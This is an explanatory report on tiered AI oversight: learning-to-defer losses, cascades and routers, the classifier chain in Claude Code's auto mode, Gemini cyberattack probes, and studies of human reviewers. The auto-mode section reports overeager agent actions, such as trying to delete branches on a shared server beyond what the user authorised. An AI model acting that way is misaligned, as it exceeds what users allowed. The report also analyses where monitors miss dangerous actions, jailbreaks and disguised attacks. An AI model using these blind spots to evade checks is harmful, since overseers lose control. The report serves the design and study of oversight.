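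The 2025 result is limited in the common setup where the check is already trained and only the deferral rule is learned. With more than two judges, counting the check, its proof of realizable consistency assumes that at most one of them is right on any given case. Human reviewers often agree on the right answer, so a company with several of them couldn't rely on that guarantee.

### Results with real human labels

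Mozannar and Sontag tested their loss on CIFAR10H, the set of small pictures labeled by many people that Levi used. They simulated a typical annotator by picking one of each picture's roughly 50 labels at random, and this simulated expert was right 95.2% of the time. Joint training gave a system accuracy of 96.3%. Comparing the two judges' estimated reliability gave 95.1%, no better than leaving every picture to the annotator.

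But the jointly trained system deferred 48% of the pictures, while the other deferred 21%. That is about 278 extra reviews per 1,000 pictures to avoid 12 errors. At $50 a review, each avoided error would cost roughly $1,160. The experiment had no penalty for deferring, so the training did nothing to limit the number of reviews.

The advantage of the specially designed losses also disappeared in later tests. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues compared several methods on data with human labels, and simple ones did about as well.

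| System accuracy | Threshold on the check's confidence | Comparing both judges' estimated reliability | 2020 loss | 2023 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR10H) | 96.6% | 96.8% | 96.0% | 96.9% |
| Offensive tweets | 92.6% | 92.1% | 91.3% | 92.4% |
| Whether a defendant will reoffend | 67.8% | 67.7% | 66.8% | 67.0% |
| Heavily distorted photographs | 75.6% | 74.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
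| Cloudy areas on chest X-rays | 89.9% | 90.5% | 90.8% | 91.3% |

The plain threshold, which takes no account of the expert, was the best of these four methods on three of the five tasks and fell noticeably behind only on the X-rays. Perhaps the human labellers' reliability varied too little from case to case, or too unpredictably, for a learned rule to use. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues recommend trying the comparison of estimated reliability first. The newer losses in the 2024 paper by Mao and colleagues made little difference. On CIFAR10H, the six losses they compared all scored between 96.3% and 96.8%, with differences about as large as the variation between runs.

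The theory is right that confidence alone can be a bad trigger, but a more elaborate one may not help. A company can find out by checking whether its experts' accuracy differs much between kinds of cases. If the differences are small, a confidence threshold is enough.

A deferral rule that improves overall accuracy can still make matters worse for one group. Mozannar and Sontag studied how often harmless tweets were flagged as hateful or offensive. A classifier working alone flagged harmless tweets in African-American English at a rate 23 percentage points higher than other harmless tweets. For a simulated expert who was equally accurate on both kinds of tweet, the gap was 3 points. When the system chose between the classifier and the expert by comparing their estimated reliability, the gap grew to 45 points. An overseer therefore has to measure error rates for the whole system, because the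 error rates of its parts can be misleading.

### Several experts with different fees

When several judges are available, it is optimal to choose the one with the lowest expected cost, counting both errors and fees. Here is an invented case with a cheap check, a general reviewer and a specialist.

| Judge | Chance of being right | Fee | Expected cost if an error costs $1,000 | Expected cost if an error costs $10,000 |
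|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check | 70% | almost nothing | $300 | $3,000 |
| General reviewer | 85% | $50 | $200 | $1,550 |
| Specialist | 95% | $200 | $250 | $700 |

The general reviewer is the best choice at the lower stakes and the specialist at the higher ones. Sending the case through all three in turn would have different savings and losses.

Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*, give a way to learn such choices. The cost of expert j is α_j if the expert is wrong, plus a fee β_j in every case. The model gets one extra class per expert, and the surrogate is

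ℓ(y) + Σ_j (1 − c_j)·ℓ(expert j),

where ℓ is an ordinary classification loss, such as cross-entropy, for choosing the option in brackets, and c_j is expert j's cost on that case, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Experts who are cheap and right get the most weight. With one expert and no fee, this becomes the 2020 loss.

Training a system without a fee for consulting experts can make it consult them much more often for little gain in accuracy. In 2025, Mao and colleagues tested a new loss that penalized only errors, using two simulated experts, each reliable on a different 30% of the categories. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the system reached 96.1% accuracy, with the model deciding 27% of cases itself and sending the rest to the experts. With the loss from their 2023 paper, the system reached 95.8% while the model decided 79%. If the experts were people, the extra 0.3 points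 of accuracy would have required about three and a half times as many reviews.

### Choosing what the expert gets to see

An expert's accuracy depends partly on the information that comes with the case. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil et al., 2026) describes a system that chooses an expert and a source of extra information, called advice, at the same time. The sources can have fees, and the system must choose before seeing what they contain.

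The optimal rule finds the best information source for each expert, including no source, and then compares the experts. Suppose that a $20 access log would raise the general reviewer's accuracy in the table from 85% to 96%. At the lower stakes, the reviewer with the log would cost $40 in expected errors plus $70 in fees, or $110, less than half the cost of the specialist. A system that chose the expert first and the information afterwards might miss this combination.

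Montreuil and colleagues show that a natural way to learn the two choices together, multiplying a training loss for choosing the expert by one for choosing the source, can select the wrong expert however much data it has. In their example, expert 1 has an expected loss of 0.10 without advice and 0.90 with it, and expert 2 has an expected loss of 0.20 either way. The best choice is expert 1 without advice. But one version of the method in effect scores each expert by twice the square root of the product of its two expected losses, which gives 0.60 for expert 1 and 0.40 for expert 2. It therefore chooses expert 2, because it counts expert 1's high loss with advice even though expert 1 would be used without advice.

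Their own method uses one expert, working without advice, as the reference. It estimates how often every other combination fails when the reference is right and when the reference is wrong, then averages the two rates, weighted by how often the reference is right or wrong. If a combination fails 10% of the time when the reference is right and 60% when it is wrong, and the reference is wrong 20% of the time, the combination's error rate is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 20%.

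The gains were small. In a test on checking factual claims, with retrieved passages as advice, the method's combined error and fees were 0.576, compared with 0.584 for a model that treated every pair of expert and source as a class. In a test on detecting fraud, the figures were 0.253 and 0.258. All the experts were AI models. The comparisons used development data that was also used for tuning, so the results may somewhat overstate how well every method performs.

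### Getting the data

To learn where an expert does better than a check, a company needs cases that record the check's verdict, the expert's verdict and the right answer, which must come from a source other than the expert. If the company treats its experts' verdicts as the truth, the experts will appear never to make mistakes, and the learned rule will reduce to Chow's. For chest X-rays, Mozannar, Lang and colleagues suggest using the consensus of three or more radiologists, excluding the one being assessed. A company could also use test cases with known answers, or faults that came to light later.

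Each labelled case shows only whether the expert was right that one time, so estimating p_expert requires pooling similar cases. If experts are right about 90% of the time on some kind of output, measuring that rate to within 5 percentage points takes about 140 cases with known answers. Doing this for 20 kinds of output takes 2,800 cases, which would fill the invented company's entire review capacity for 28 days.

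Mozannar and Sontag found a way to train a system with few expert labels. In their CIFAR10H experiment, they had human labels for only 5,000 of the 55,000 training pictures. They trained a model on those 5,000 to predict when the annotator would be wrong, used its predictions for the other 50,000, and then trained the whole system. This gave 96.3% accuracy, compared with 96.0% when they trained on the 50,000 first and then adjusted the model using the 5,000. However, they had the right answer for every picture, and an overseer rarely has the right answers for the outputs it has to judge.

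Once the system is running, experts judge only the cases it defers. If it wrongly treats some kind of output as one the check handles well, experts never see those outputs and the mistake goes unnoticed. The company can address this by sending experts some cases at random, with a known probability, and giving each one more weight in training. If it reviews 1% of some kind of output at random, each reviewed case counts 100 times. Montreuil and colleagues prove that this kind of weighting gives the right answer on average when some advice is missing, as long as every source has some chance of being selected and that chance doesn't depend on the current case's label or on what the source contains.

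Estimates become noisier when a few heavily weighted cases stand in for many unseen ones. Information available for every case can reduce this noise. In a simulation where the learner saw only a quarter of the paid outcomes, Montreuil and colleagues reduced the variance of the estimate by 47.5% by using a reference expert. An overseer could perhaps use the cheap check's verdicts in the same way, although the method also needs the right answer for every case.

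### Experts who change and experts who are busy

A learned rule reflects the experts as they were when the company collected its data. People gain experience, leave or get tired, and a new version of a reviewing model may fail on different cases. If the experts' accuracy on some kind of output fell from 90% to 80%, detecting the drop under the usual statistical standards would take about 200 cases with known answers from before it and 200 from after. If that kind of output made up a tenth of the experts' work, the second 200 would take 20 days to collect, and in the meantime the rule would choose which cases to send based on outdated assumptions.

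A change of expert is easier to handle when the expert is a model, because the company can run the new version on its old labelled cases in an afternoon, which it can't do with a new hire. For human reviewers, a simpler rule with a few broad categories may be better, since it takes fewer cases to update.

Limited review capacity raises the price of a review in the optimal rule. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, a cap on the share of deferred cases is equivalent to some fixed cost of deferring, c. Suppose that 3,000 of the invented company's daily outputs would each justify a $50 review, but its experts can review only 100 a day. The company should then raise c until only 100 outputs qualify. If reviewing the hundredth-best output would reduce the expected cost of errors by $400, the effective price of a review is about $400, even though the expert charges $50.

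This controls the average number of deferrals, but not the number on a given day. If cases arrive independently and the rule defers 100 a day on average, the experts will receive more than 100 on nearly half of all days. Aiming for an average of 80 would reduce that to between one and two days in a hundred, but would leave a fifth of the experts' time unused on a typical day. The company could fill that time with the randomly chosen cases it needs for training, since those can wait when the queue is full.

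## What is gained by chaining checks of rising cost?

A cascade is a series of checks in order of rising cost, in which each check settles some cases and passes on the rest. An influential early example is the face detector in *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features* (Viola and Jones, 2001), which was fast enough for live video.

To find faces of every size, a program has to examine a small window at every position and scale in a picture, and almost none of those windows contain a face. *Robust Real-Time Face Detection* (Viola and Jones, 2004) describes a test with 507 faces and 75 million windows, or one face for every 148,000 windows. Its detector is a cascade of 38 checks. The first makes just two brightness comparisons, such as whether the area around the eyes is darker than the cheeks. It rejects about half of the windows without a face and keeps nearly all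 of the faces. The second makes ten comparisons and rejects 80% of non-faces. Running all 38 checks takes more than 80,000 operations, but most windows are rejected early, so the average window took only 270 processor instructions.

Viola and Jones compared a single 200-feature classifier with a cascade of ten 20-feature classifiers. The two were about equally accurate, but the cascade was nearly ten times as fast.

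The error rates of such a cascade are products:

false positive rate = f₁ · f₂ · … · f_K

detection rate = d₁ · d₂ · … · d_K

Here f_i is the share of non-faces that check i keeps, and d_i is the share of faces it keeps. If ten checks each keep 99% of faces and 30% of non-faces, the cascade keeps about 90% of faces and only six in a million non-faces. A cascade can therefore work very well even if each check is poor at rejecting non-faces, as long as each check almost never rejects a face.

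Both rates must be measured on the cases that reach check i, which are harder than average because the earlier checks have removed the easy ones. Viola and Jones therefore trained each new check on the false alarms of the checks before it. An overseer who tests every check on ordinary outputs and multiplies the resulting rates will usually underestimate the number of false alarms.

The expected cost per case, with three checks, is

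c₁ + p₁·c₂ + p₁·p₂·c₃,

where c_i is the cost of check i and p_i is the share of cases that it passes on. Suppose the invented company's automated check passes on 5% of its 100,000 daily outputs and the stronger model passes on 2% of those. The company then pays $100 for the automated check, $500 for the stronger model and $5,000 for 100 expert reviews. The total is $5,600 a day, compared with $5 million for having experts review everything. If each tier catches 95% of the harmful outputs that reach it, the company catches about 17 of the day's 20. Nearly 90% of the money goes to the experts, so a stronger model that passed on half as many cases would save far more than a free automated check would.

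### Filter chains, uncertain bands and routers

The face detector is a filter chain, in which only flagged cases go on to the next check. For oversight, this means that an output goes through as soon as any check clears it. With a cheap check followed by a stronger one,

miss rate = 1 − (1 − m_cheap)·(1 − m_strong)

false positive rate = f_cheap · f_strong,

where m is a check's miss rate, f is its false positive rate, and the stronger check's rates apply to the outputs that the cheap check flagged. Adding a check reduces false positives but can only add misses. The miss rate can't fall below m_cheap, however good the stronger check is, because the stronger check never sees the outputs that the cheap one cleared.

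In an uncertain-band chain, the cheap check clears outputs with low scores, blocks those with high scores, and passes the rest to the next check. The earlier example with prices for errors followed the same pattern, because a review was worthwhile only if the chance of harm was between 0.5% and 75%.

Here is an invented set of outputs, sorted by the cheap check's score.

| Score | Harmful outputs | Harmless outputs |
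|---|---|---|
| Low | 50 | 94,900 |
| Middle | 300 | 5,000 |
| High | 650 | 100 |

Suppose the stronger check catches 90% of the harmful outputs it receives and wrongly flags 4% of the harmless ones. A filter chain would send it every output with a middle or high score, while an uncertain-band chain would send it only those with a middle score.

| | Filter chain | Uncertain-band chain |
|---|---|---|
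| Cases the stronger check sees | 6,050 | 5,300 |
| Harmful outputs missed | 145 of 1,000 | 80 of 1,000 |
| Harmless outputs blocked | 204 of 100,000 | 300 of 100,000 |

The uncertain-band chain misses fewer harmful outputs because the stronger check can't overturn the cheap check's most confident flags. The gap would be smaller if the stronger check rarely made mistakes on these obvious cases. Neither chain can catch the 50 harmful outputs with low scores.

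A router instead picks one judge for each case before any check has given a verdict, for example by sending database changes to an expert and spelling corrections to the automated check. No case goes to two judges, but the router can't use anything that a cheap check would have discovered.

A cascade pays for the cheap check even when the case goes up anyway. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) warns that a cascade can therefore cost more than sending every case straight to the stronger judge. A cascade of two judges saves money only if

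c_cheap / c_strong < 1 − p,

where p is the share of cases passed on. The $0.001 automated check meets this condition in front of the $0.10 model unless it passes on 99% of cases or more. But if the company put a $15 AI code review in front of a $50 expert, the AI would have to settle more than 30% of cases before it saved anything.

### A filter chain for a coding agent

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked users for permission before it ran commands or changed files. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), users accepted 93% of these requests, and the constant prompts led to approval fatigue. Auto mode replaces most of the requests with a chain of filters.

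The software starts with a fixed list of tools that can't change anything, such as those that read files or search text. Actions that use these tools run immediately, as do actions that the user's own rules allow. The software suspends any user rule broad enough to permit arbitrary code, because such a rule would let the most dangerous commands skip the later checks. The agent can also edit files inside the project folder without a further check, since the user can review those edits in the project's version history.

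Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project, goes to a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The model first outputs a single token, yes to block or no to allow, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. The action runs if the output is no; otherwise the same model reviews it again, reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision. Only the last instruction changes between the two stages, so the system can reuse most of the computation from the first.

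| Test | After the one-token filter | After the reasoning stage |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, among 10,000 real calls by Anthropic employees | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, among 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Dangerous actions missed, among 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

In an overeager action, the agent tries to help but exceeds what the user authorized. For example, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches (separate lines of work on a program), and the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server.

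The reasoning stage dismissed about 95% of the filter's false alarms, but also about 11% of the overeager actions the filter had caught. The 17% miss rate is based on only nine misses among 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The 17% may also be an underestimate, because the set includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards, and so leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

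In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the classifier would treat this as permission to overwrite the change's history. Anthropic tried different instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. More reasoning about the same conversation may not reveal what the user wanted, but the user could clarify that in a few seconds.

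The rules at the start of the chain can also cause misses. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that in an outside test with deliberately ambiguous tasks, auto mode missed most of the risky actions, many of which were file edits that never reached the classifier.

Anthropic says auto mode is a large improvement for people who had turned off permission requests, but not a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes systems. But many users don't review carefully, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that auto mode matched or outperformed human approval.

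### The same error rates when danger is rare

Suppose that one call in 10,000 is dangerous. This base rate is invented, but the error rates in the table below are auto mode's.

| In a million calls | One-token filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous calls blocked | 93 | 83 |
| Dangerous calls missed | 7 | 17 |
| Harmless calls blocked | 85,000 | 4,000 |
| Share of blocks that are correct | 0.1% | 2% |

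Even with both stages, 98% of the blocks are mistakes. If one call in 1,000 were dangerous, about five in six blocks would be mistakes.

The reasoning stage prevents about 81,000 false blocks but adds ten misses. Whether this is a good trade depends on what a false block costs. If each one took a minute of a $50-an-hour employee's time, the 81,000 would cost $67,500, or about $6,500 for each extra miss. The reasoning stage would then be worthwhile unless the average missed action did more damage than that. If a false block cost only one cent of computing while the agent tried something else, the break-even point would be about $80 of damage per miss.

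After a false block in auto mode, the agent usually just receives the reason for the block and looks for a safer way to continue. But after three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the system stops the agent and asks the user. With the one-token filter alone, an average session would reach 20 false blocks after about 235 calls, and users would soon face frequent interruptions again. With both stages, it would reach 20 after about 5,000 calls.

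False blocks are a much bigger burden when an expert has to review each one. At the invented company, auto mode's error rates would produce about 17 correct flags and 400 false ones a day, about four times the 100 cases the experts can review. To bring the total within that limit, another filter would have to cut the false positive rate from 0.4% to about 0.08%, which would probably add misses.

### An uncertain band for Gemini

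Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested an uncertain-band chain on prompts sent to Google's language model Gemini. The aim was to detect people seeking help with cyberattacks. The cheap check is a probe, which reads activations that Gemini computes anyway while processing the prompt, so it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as asking a language model. The stronger check is a language model, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, with instructions for recognizing attacks. If s is the probe's score and τ₁ and τ₂ are the two thresholds, the verdict is

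harmless, if s ≤ τ₁

the language model's verdict, if τ₁ < s < τ₂

attack, if s ≥ τ₂.

To choose the thresholds, Kramár and colleagues start by sending every prompt to the language model. They then reassign prompts to the probe from either end of its score range, each time choosing the end where skipping a language model call adds less error. Some of these steps reduce the error, because the probe is sometimes right when the language model is wrong.

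At the best setting, the chain used the language model on about 8% of prompts and had a lower error than either the probe or the language model alone. Kramár and colleagues also report that a chain can beat Gemini 2.5 Flash at roughly 1/50 of its cost. These figures don't quite match. Using the model on 8% of prompts would normally cost about a twelfth as much as using it on all of them, and an appendix gives the share at the same setting as about 3%. The 1/50 figure may come from a cheaper setting, but the saving is large by any of these figures.

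The improvement in accuracy is much less certain. The 95% confidence intervals overlap at most settings, and the comparison uses the setting that did best on the test data. The error score also counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack, so a chain with a low score can still miss many attacks.

The probe and the language model had quite different weaknesses.

| | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
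|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions wrongly flagged | 6.7% | 14% |
| Short attack requests missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks hidden in very long prompts missed | 3% | 6% |
| Attacks built up over several messages missed | 26% | 14% |
| Attacks using known jailbreaks missed | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks that an AI had rewritten as stories missed | 42% | 21% |

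Jailbreaks are changes to a prompt meant to get around a model's safeguards. The probe caught more of these, while the language model caught more of the attacks disguised as stories, so combining them could plausibly work better than either alone. But the language model checks an attack only if the probe's score falls between the two thresholds, so it can't catch a disguised attack that the probe confidently scores as harmless.

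Distribution shift makes confident mistakes more likely. A simple probe trained on short prompts missed 99% of the attacks in very long ones, because it averaged its scores over the whole prompt and the harmless text diluted the signal. The probe in the table was also trained on short prompts, but it uses the highest-scoring stretch of text instead of the average, and it missed only 3%. Kramár and colleagues largely solved the problem of length this way, but they say their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

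### When two checks make the same mistakes

A filter chain blocks an output only if both checks flag it, so multiplying their miss rates does not justify adding the second check. Multiplying is valid when both checks examine every output, a flag from either one is enough to block it, and their errors are independent. Under those conditions, two checks that each miss 10% of harmful outputs would together miss 1%.

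Independence is the hardest requirement to meet. If each check misses a share m of harmful outputs, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

share missed by both = m² + ρ·m·(1 − m).

With m = 10%, the results are as follows.

| Correlation between misses | Total missed if either flag blocks | Total missed if both must flag |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 19% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 17.2% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 14.5% |
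| 0.8 | 8.2% | 11.8% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

When either flag is enough, an extra check that would remove nine tenths of the misses if errors were independent removes less than half of them at a correlation of 0.5, and none at a correlation of 1. A filter chain lets through fewer harmful outputs when misses are correlated, because the first check has already missed most of the outputs that the stronger check would wrongly clear. But correlated errors also make the chain worse at removing false alarms, which is its purpose. If two checks each flag 10% of harmless outputs, together they block 1% of them when their errors are independent and 5.5% when the correlation is 0.5.

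Checks are likely to share errors if they use the same model or the same information. Auto mode's two stages share both, so their errors are probably correlated. Elsewhere in the system, Anthropic deliberately gives its checks different information. One check scans web pages and files for hidden instructions and warns the agent about anything suspicious. The classifier that judges the agent's actions sees only the user's messages and the actions. It never reads the web page or the agent's explanations, so instructions in a malicious page can't reach it directly and the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. When Anthropic let the classifier read this extra material, it did worse on the test of overeager actions.

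Using a different model for the second check may help less than giving it different information, since different models often fail on the same cases. A company can measure how often both checks fail together by running them on the same harmful outputs, but it needs many outputs to show that this is rare. The formula for rare groups given earlier requires at least 299, with every one caught by at least one check, to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% get past both.

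### How many models to chain

Shared errors also limit how long a useful chain can be. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) tested cascades built from a pool of eight language models on five benchmarks, with nine ways of deciding when to pass a question on. Cascades of two models were 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model available for the same budget. Allowing three, four or five models did not improve accuracy in 118 of 135 comparisons, and never added more than 0.43 points.

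Bouchard then simulated better confidence scores to find out why. The simulated scores had an AUROC of 0.9, compared with 0.63 to 0.80 for the real ones. When they reflected only whether the current model was right, adding a third model gained 0.4 to 1.1 points on four of the five benchmarks. When they mostly reflected how hard a question was for all the models, the gain vanished, although the AUROC was still 0.9. With such scores, many of the questions passed on are ones the next model also gets wrong. On three benchmarks, using these scores to choose which questions to pass on was slightly worse than choosing the same number at random.

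This is the same problem as with the customer forecast that neither the check nor the expert could judge, but here Bouchard could measure its effect. The result concerns language models answering questions, so it doesn't rule out a third tier of people, who may know things that none of the models do. But it suggests that a company with two automated tiers should be sceptical about paying for a third.

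### Choosing a judge before or after the first verdict

Whether a cascade or a router does better depends mainly on whether the useful information is available before a model answers or only afterwards. *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs* (Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev, 2024) compares them on two tasks chosen to be opposites. In software repair, running tests shows whether a repair works, but it is hard to predict which model will succeed. The other task mixes mathematics and programming questions, with some models specialized in each, so the type of question is a good guide to which model to use. The scores below are for answer quality, averaged over a range of budgets.

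| Method | Software repair, ten models | Mathematics and programming |
|---|---|---|
| Router | 40.5 | 58.2 |
| Cascade with a simple threshold | 38.5 | 47.0 |
| Cascade that also predicts how later models will do | 53.2 | 52.6 |
| Combination of routing and cascading | 54.1 | 58.2 |

The simple cascade did badly on software repair even though it had perfect information about each answer. A test result is either a pass or a fail, so the cascade's threshold could only accept every answer or keep running more models until one passed. The improved cascade could also stop when the remaining models were unlikely to succeed. The software result is somewhat optimistic for real use, because Dekoninck and colleagues checked the repairs with the benchmark's own tests, which a company wouldn't have for a new fault. On other tasks, where quality was hard to estimate either before or after an answer,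 the combination's advantage was at most 1.2 points.

*RLCascadeRouter* (2026) also found a small advantage for choosing models step by step. Its system, trained to choose among 13 language models, scored 68.81% on average, 0.97 points above the best router that chose only once, but it cost more in total.

An overseer often knows the stakes of an action before running any check, but usually finds signs of a fault only by checking the output. A company could therefore send some actions, such as deleting a production database, directly to a person and run the rest through a cascade of checks.

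## Do human reviewers do better on the cases sent to them?

Tiered oversight gives human reviewers the final say on the cases sent to them, so it works only if they judge those cases better than the automated checks do. A reviewer who is less accurate than the check overall may still be more accurate on the few cases where the check has low confidence.

### Accuracy on the deferred cases

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) found a task where people did beat the AI on the cases sent to them. The task was to judge whether each of 1,918 sentences written by Gemini was factually accurate. An AI rater that could search the web was right on 87.7% of them, and the majority verdict of several crowdworkers was right on 80.6%. The researchers measured the AI's confidence by how much 50 verdicts on the same sentence agreed. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was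 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and people 71.3%. Giving people those sentences and leaving the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. They chose the threshold using the same data, so the gain may be slightly overstated, but a range of other thresholds also beat the AI alone.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried this on a much wider set of 1,886 questions about general knowledge, factual accuracy, long documents and deception. They used more than 420 crowdworkers and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. On the 952 questions in the final test, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and the crowdworkers' majority answer was right 49.9% of the time. The best routing by confidence reached 69.3%, a gain of about four questions that could easily be chance.

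People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even perfect routing could have raised accuracy by only about nine percentage points. Confidence also identified these questions poorly. On the deception questions, it separated the AI's right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance. The low-confidence questions were mostly hard for people too.

| Accuracy where the AI had low confidence (majority votes for people) | AI | People alone | People with AI help |
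|---|---|---|---|
| 280 sentences (Jain and colleagues) | 60.5% | 71.3% | 84.5% |
| 122 mixed questions (Xu and colleagues) | 37.7% | 35.2% | 38.5% |

The help in the second row consisted of the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. It raised individual participants' accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. They gained 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI had answered correctly, but only 5.3 on those it had got wrong, a gain that could be due to chance. Someone who mostly adopts the AI's correct suggestions adds little to a system that already has the AI's answer.

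Neither study's participants were experts. Some of Xu and colleagues' questions were graduate-level science problems, on which specialists would surely have beaten the crowdworkers' 44%. The result is therefore a warning for companies that use general staff for their last tier of review, but much weaker evidence about companies that use experts.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up, used 3,957 items closer to real oversight, such as deciding whether an agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was lying. The 416 raters were again crowdworkers. Their majority verdicts were right on 62.5% of items, and Anthropic's Sonnet was right on 65.3%. People were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7%, so sending people exactly those items would have raised accuracy to 78%. Some of that possible gain comes from the choice of data, because Shi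 and colleagues left out datasets on which models already did well.

People's errors also correlated less with a model's errors (0.41) than Sonnet's did with Gemini's (0.60). This is a good reason to put people in the last tier even if they are no more accurate than a third model. But this difference was hard to exploit. Across 260 combinations of datasets, confidence scores and raters, even the best routing rule for each combination averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two judges alone.

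Routing by the kind of case may help, but it can also add errors. In Xu and colleagues' data, people were good at noticing everyday fraud and manipulation, while the AI was better at technical threats. Shi and colleagues built a router that uses such patterns. It found more of the cases where people could correct the AI than a confidence-based rule did, but it also overrode more of the AI's correct answers.

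### When reviewers see the AI's verdict

A case that goes up a tier usually arrives with the lower tier's verdict attached. This can lead to automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite evidence against it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the system didn't prompt them to.

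Wrong AI suggestions can mislead even experienced reviewers. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and that of inexperienced ones fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

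The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The combination did 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone when people were more accurate than the AI, but 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate.

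In one of these experiments, people scored 81% on bird photographs, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI's advice on it.

In more than 95% of these systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. The experiments therefore tested AI advice, and they aren't evidence against a router that gives some cases to people and the rest to the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues also found no significant difference between types of participant, so using experts may not be enough to make advice work.

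Studies of doctors using recent models have had mixed results. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* summarizes a randomized study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, even though GPT-4 did well alone. A later trial found a modest improvement. Pooling separate verdicts from clinicians and AI models looks better. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports a study of more than 2,100 written cases in which groups combining the two were more accurate than either alone, because they made different errors. None of these studies gave experts only the cases on which an AI was unsure, which are the cases a last tier of human review would receive.

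Advice can remove the differences between judgments that make pooling them useful. When Shi and colleagues showed raters three candidate answers from Sonnet, the raters were right on 20.6% of the questions that Sonnet had got wrong, compared with 36.7% for unassisted raters. On detailed agent plans that were unsafe, accuracy was 81.2% with assistance and 89.7% without. Shi and colleagues didn't assign raters to the conditions at random, so other differences between the groups may explain some of these gaps.

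Reviewers' accuracy depends heavily on what they are shown. Jain and colleagues compared nine kinds of help on the low-confidence sentences, and only one clearly improved accuracy. It showed raters search results and quotations from web pages, but not the AI's reasoning, verdict or confidence. Raters' accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right and did not fall where the AI was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy further where the AI was right, but lowered it where the AI was wrong.

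The whole system reached 91.3% accuracy when it used majority verdicts from people who saw this evidence. Some of that gain probably came from practice, because people from earlier rounds could return. Once the raters had more experience, unassisted people and the AI together reached 90.3%. Showing raters the evidence no longer helped, and showing them the AI's full output with its confidence reduced accuracy. A company that finds a good way to present cases to new reviewers therefore needs to test it again once they have experience.

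### Approving one command after another

In most of these experiments, errors were common, but people who approve an agent's actions see almost only harmless ones. Before making auto mode the default in August 2026, Anthropic ran a study with 1,053 hired professional testers, who knew only that it was a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

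The testers tended to miss the same commands as the classifier, which is just as discouraging for human review. The classifier missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of those, or 5%. If their misses had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16. Having these testers review everything the classifier allowed would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

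Anthropic was evaluating its own product. The testers were not working on their own code, so a mistaken approval would not have harmed them, and a developer protecting a real project would presumably look more carefully. The comparison counts only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Overblocking probably does not explain the result, though, because auto mode had blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions in the earlier tests.

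Data from real use point the same way. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users mostly chose their own mode, so the two sets of sessions may have involved different work.

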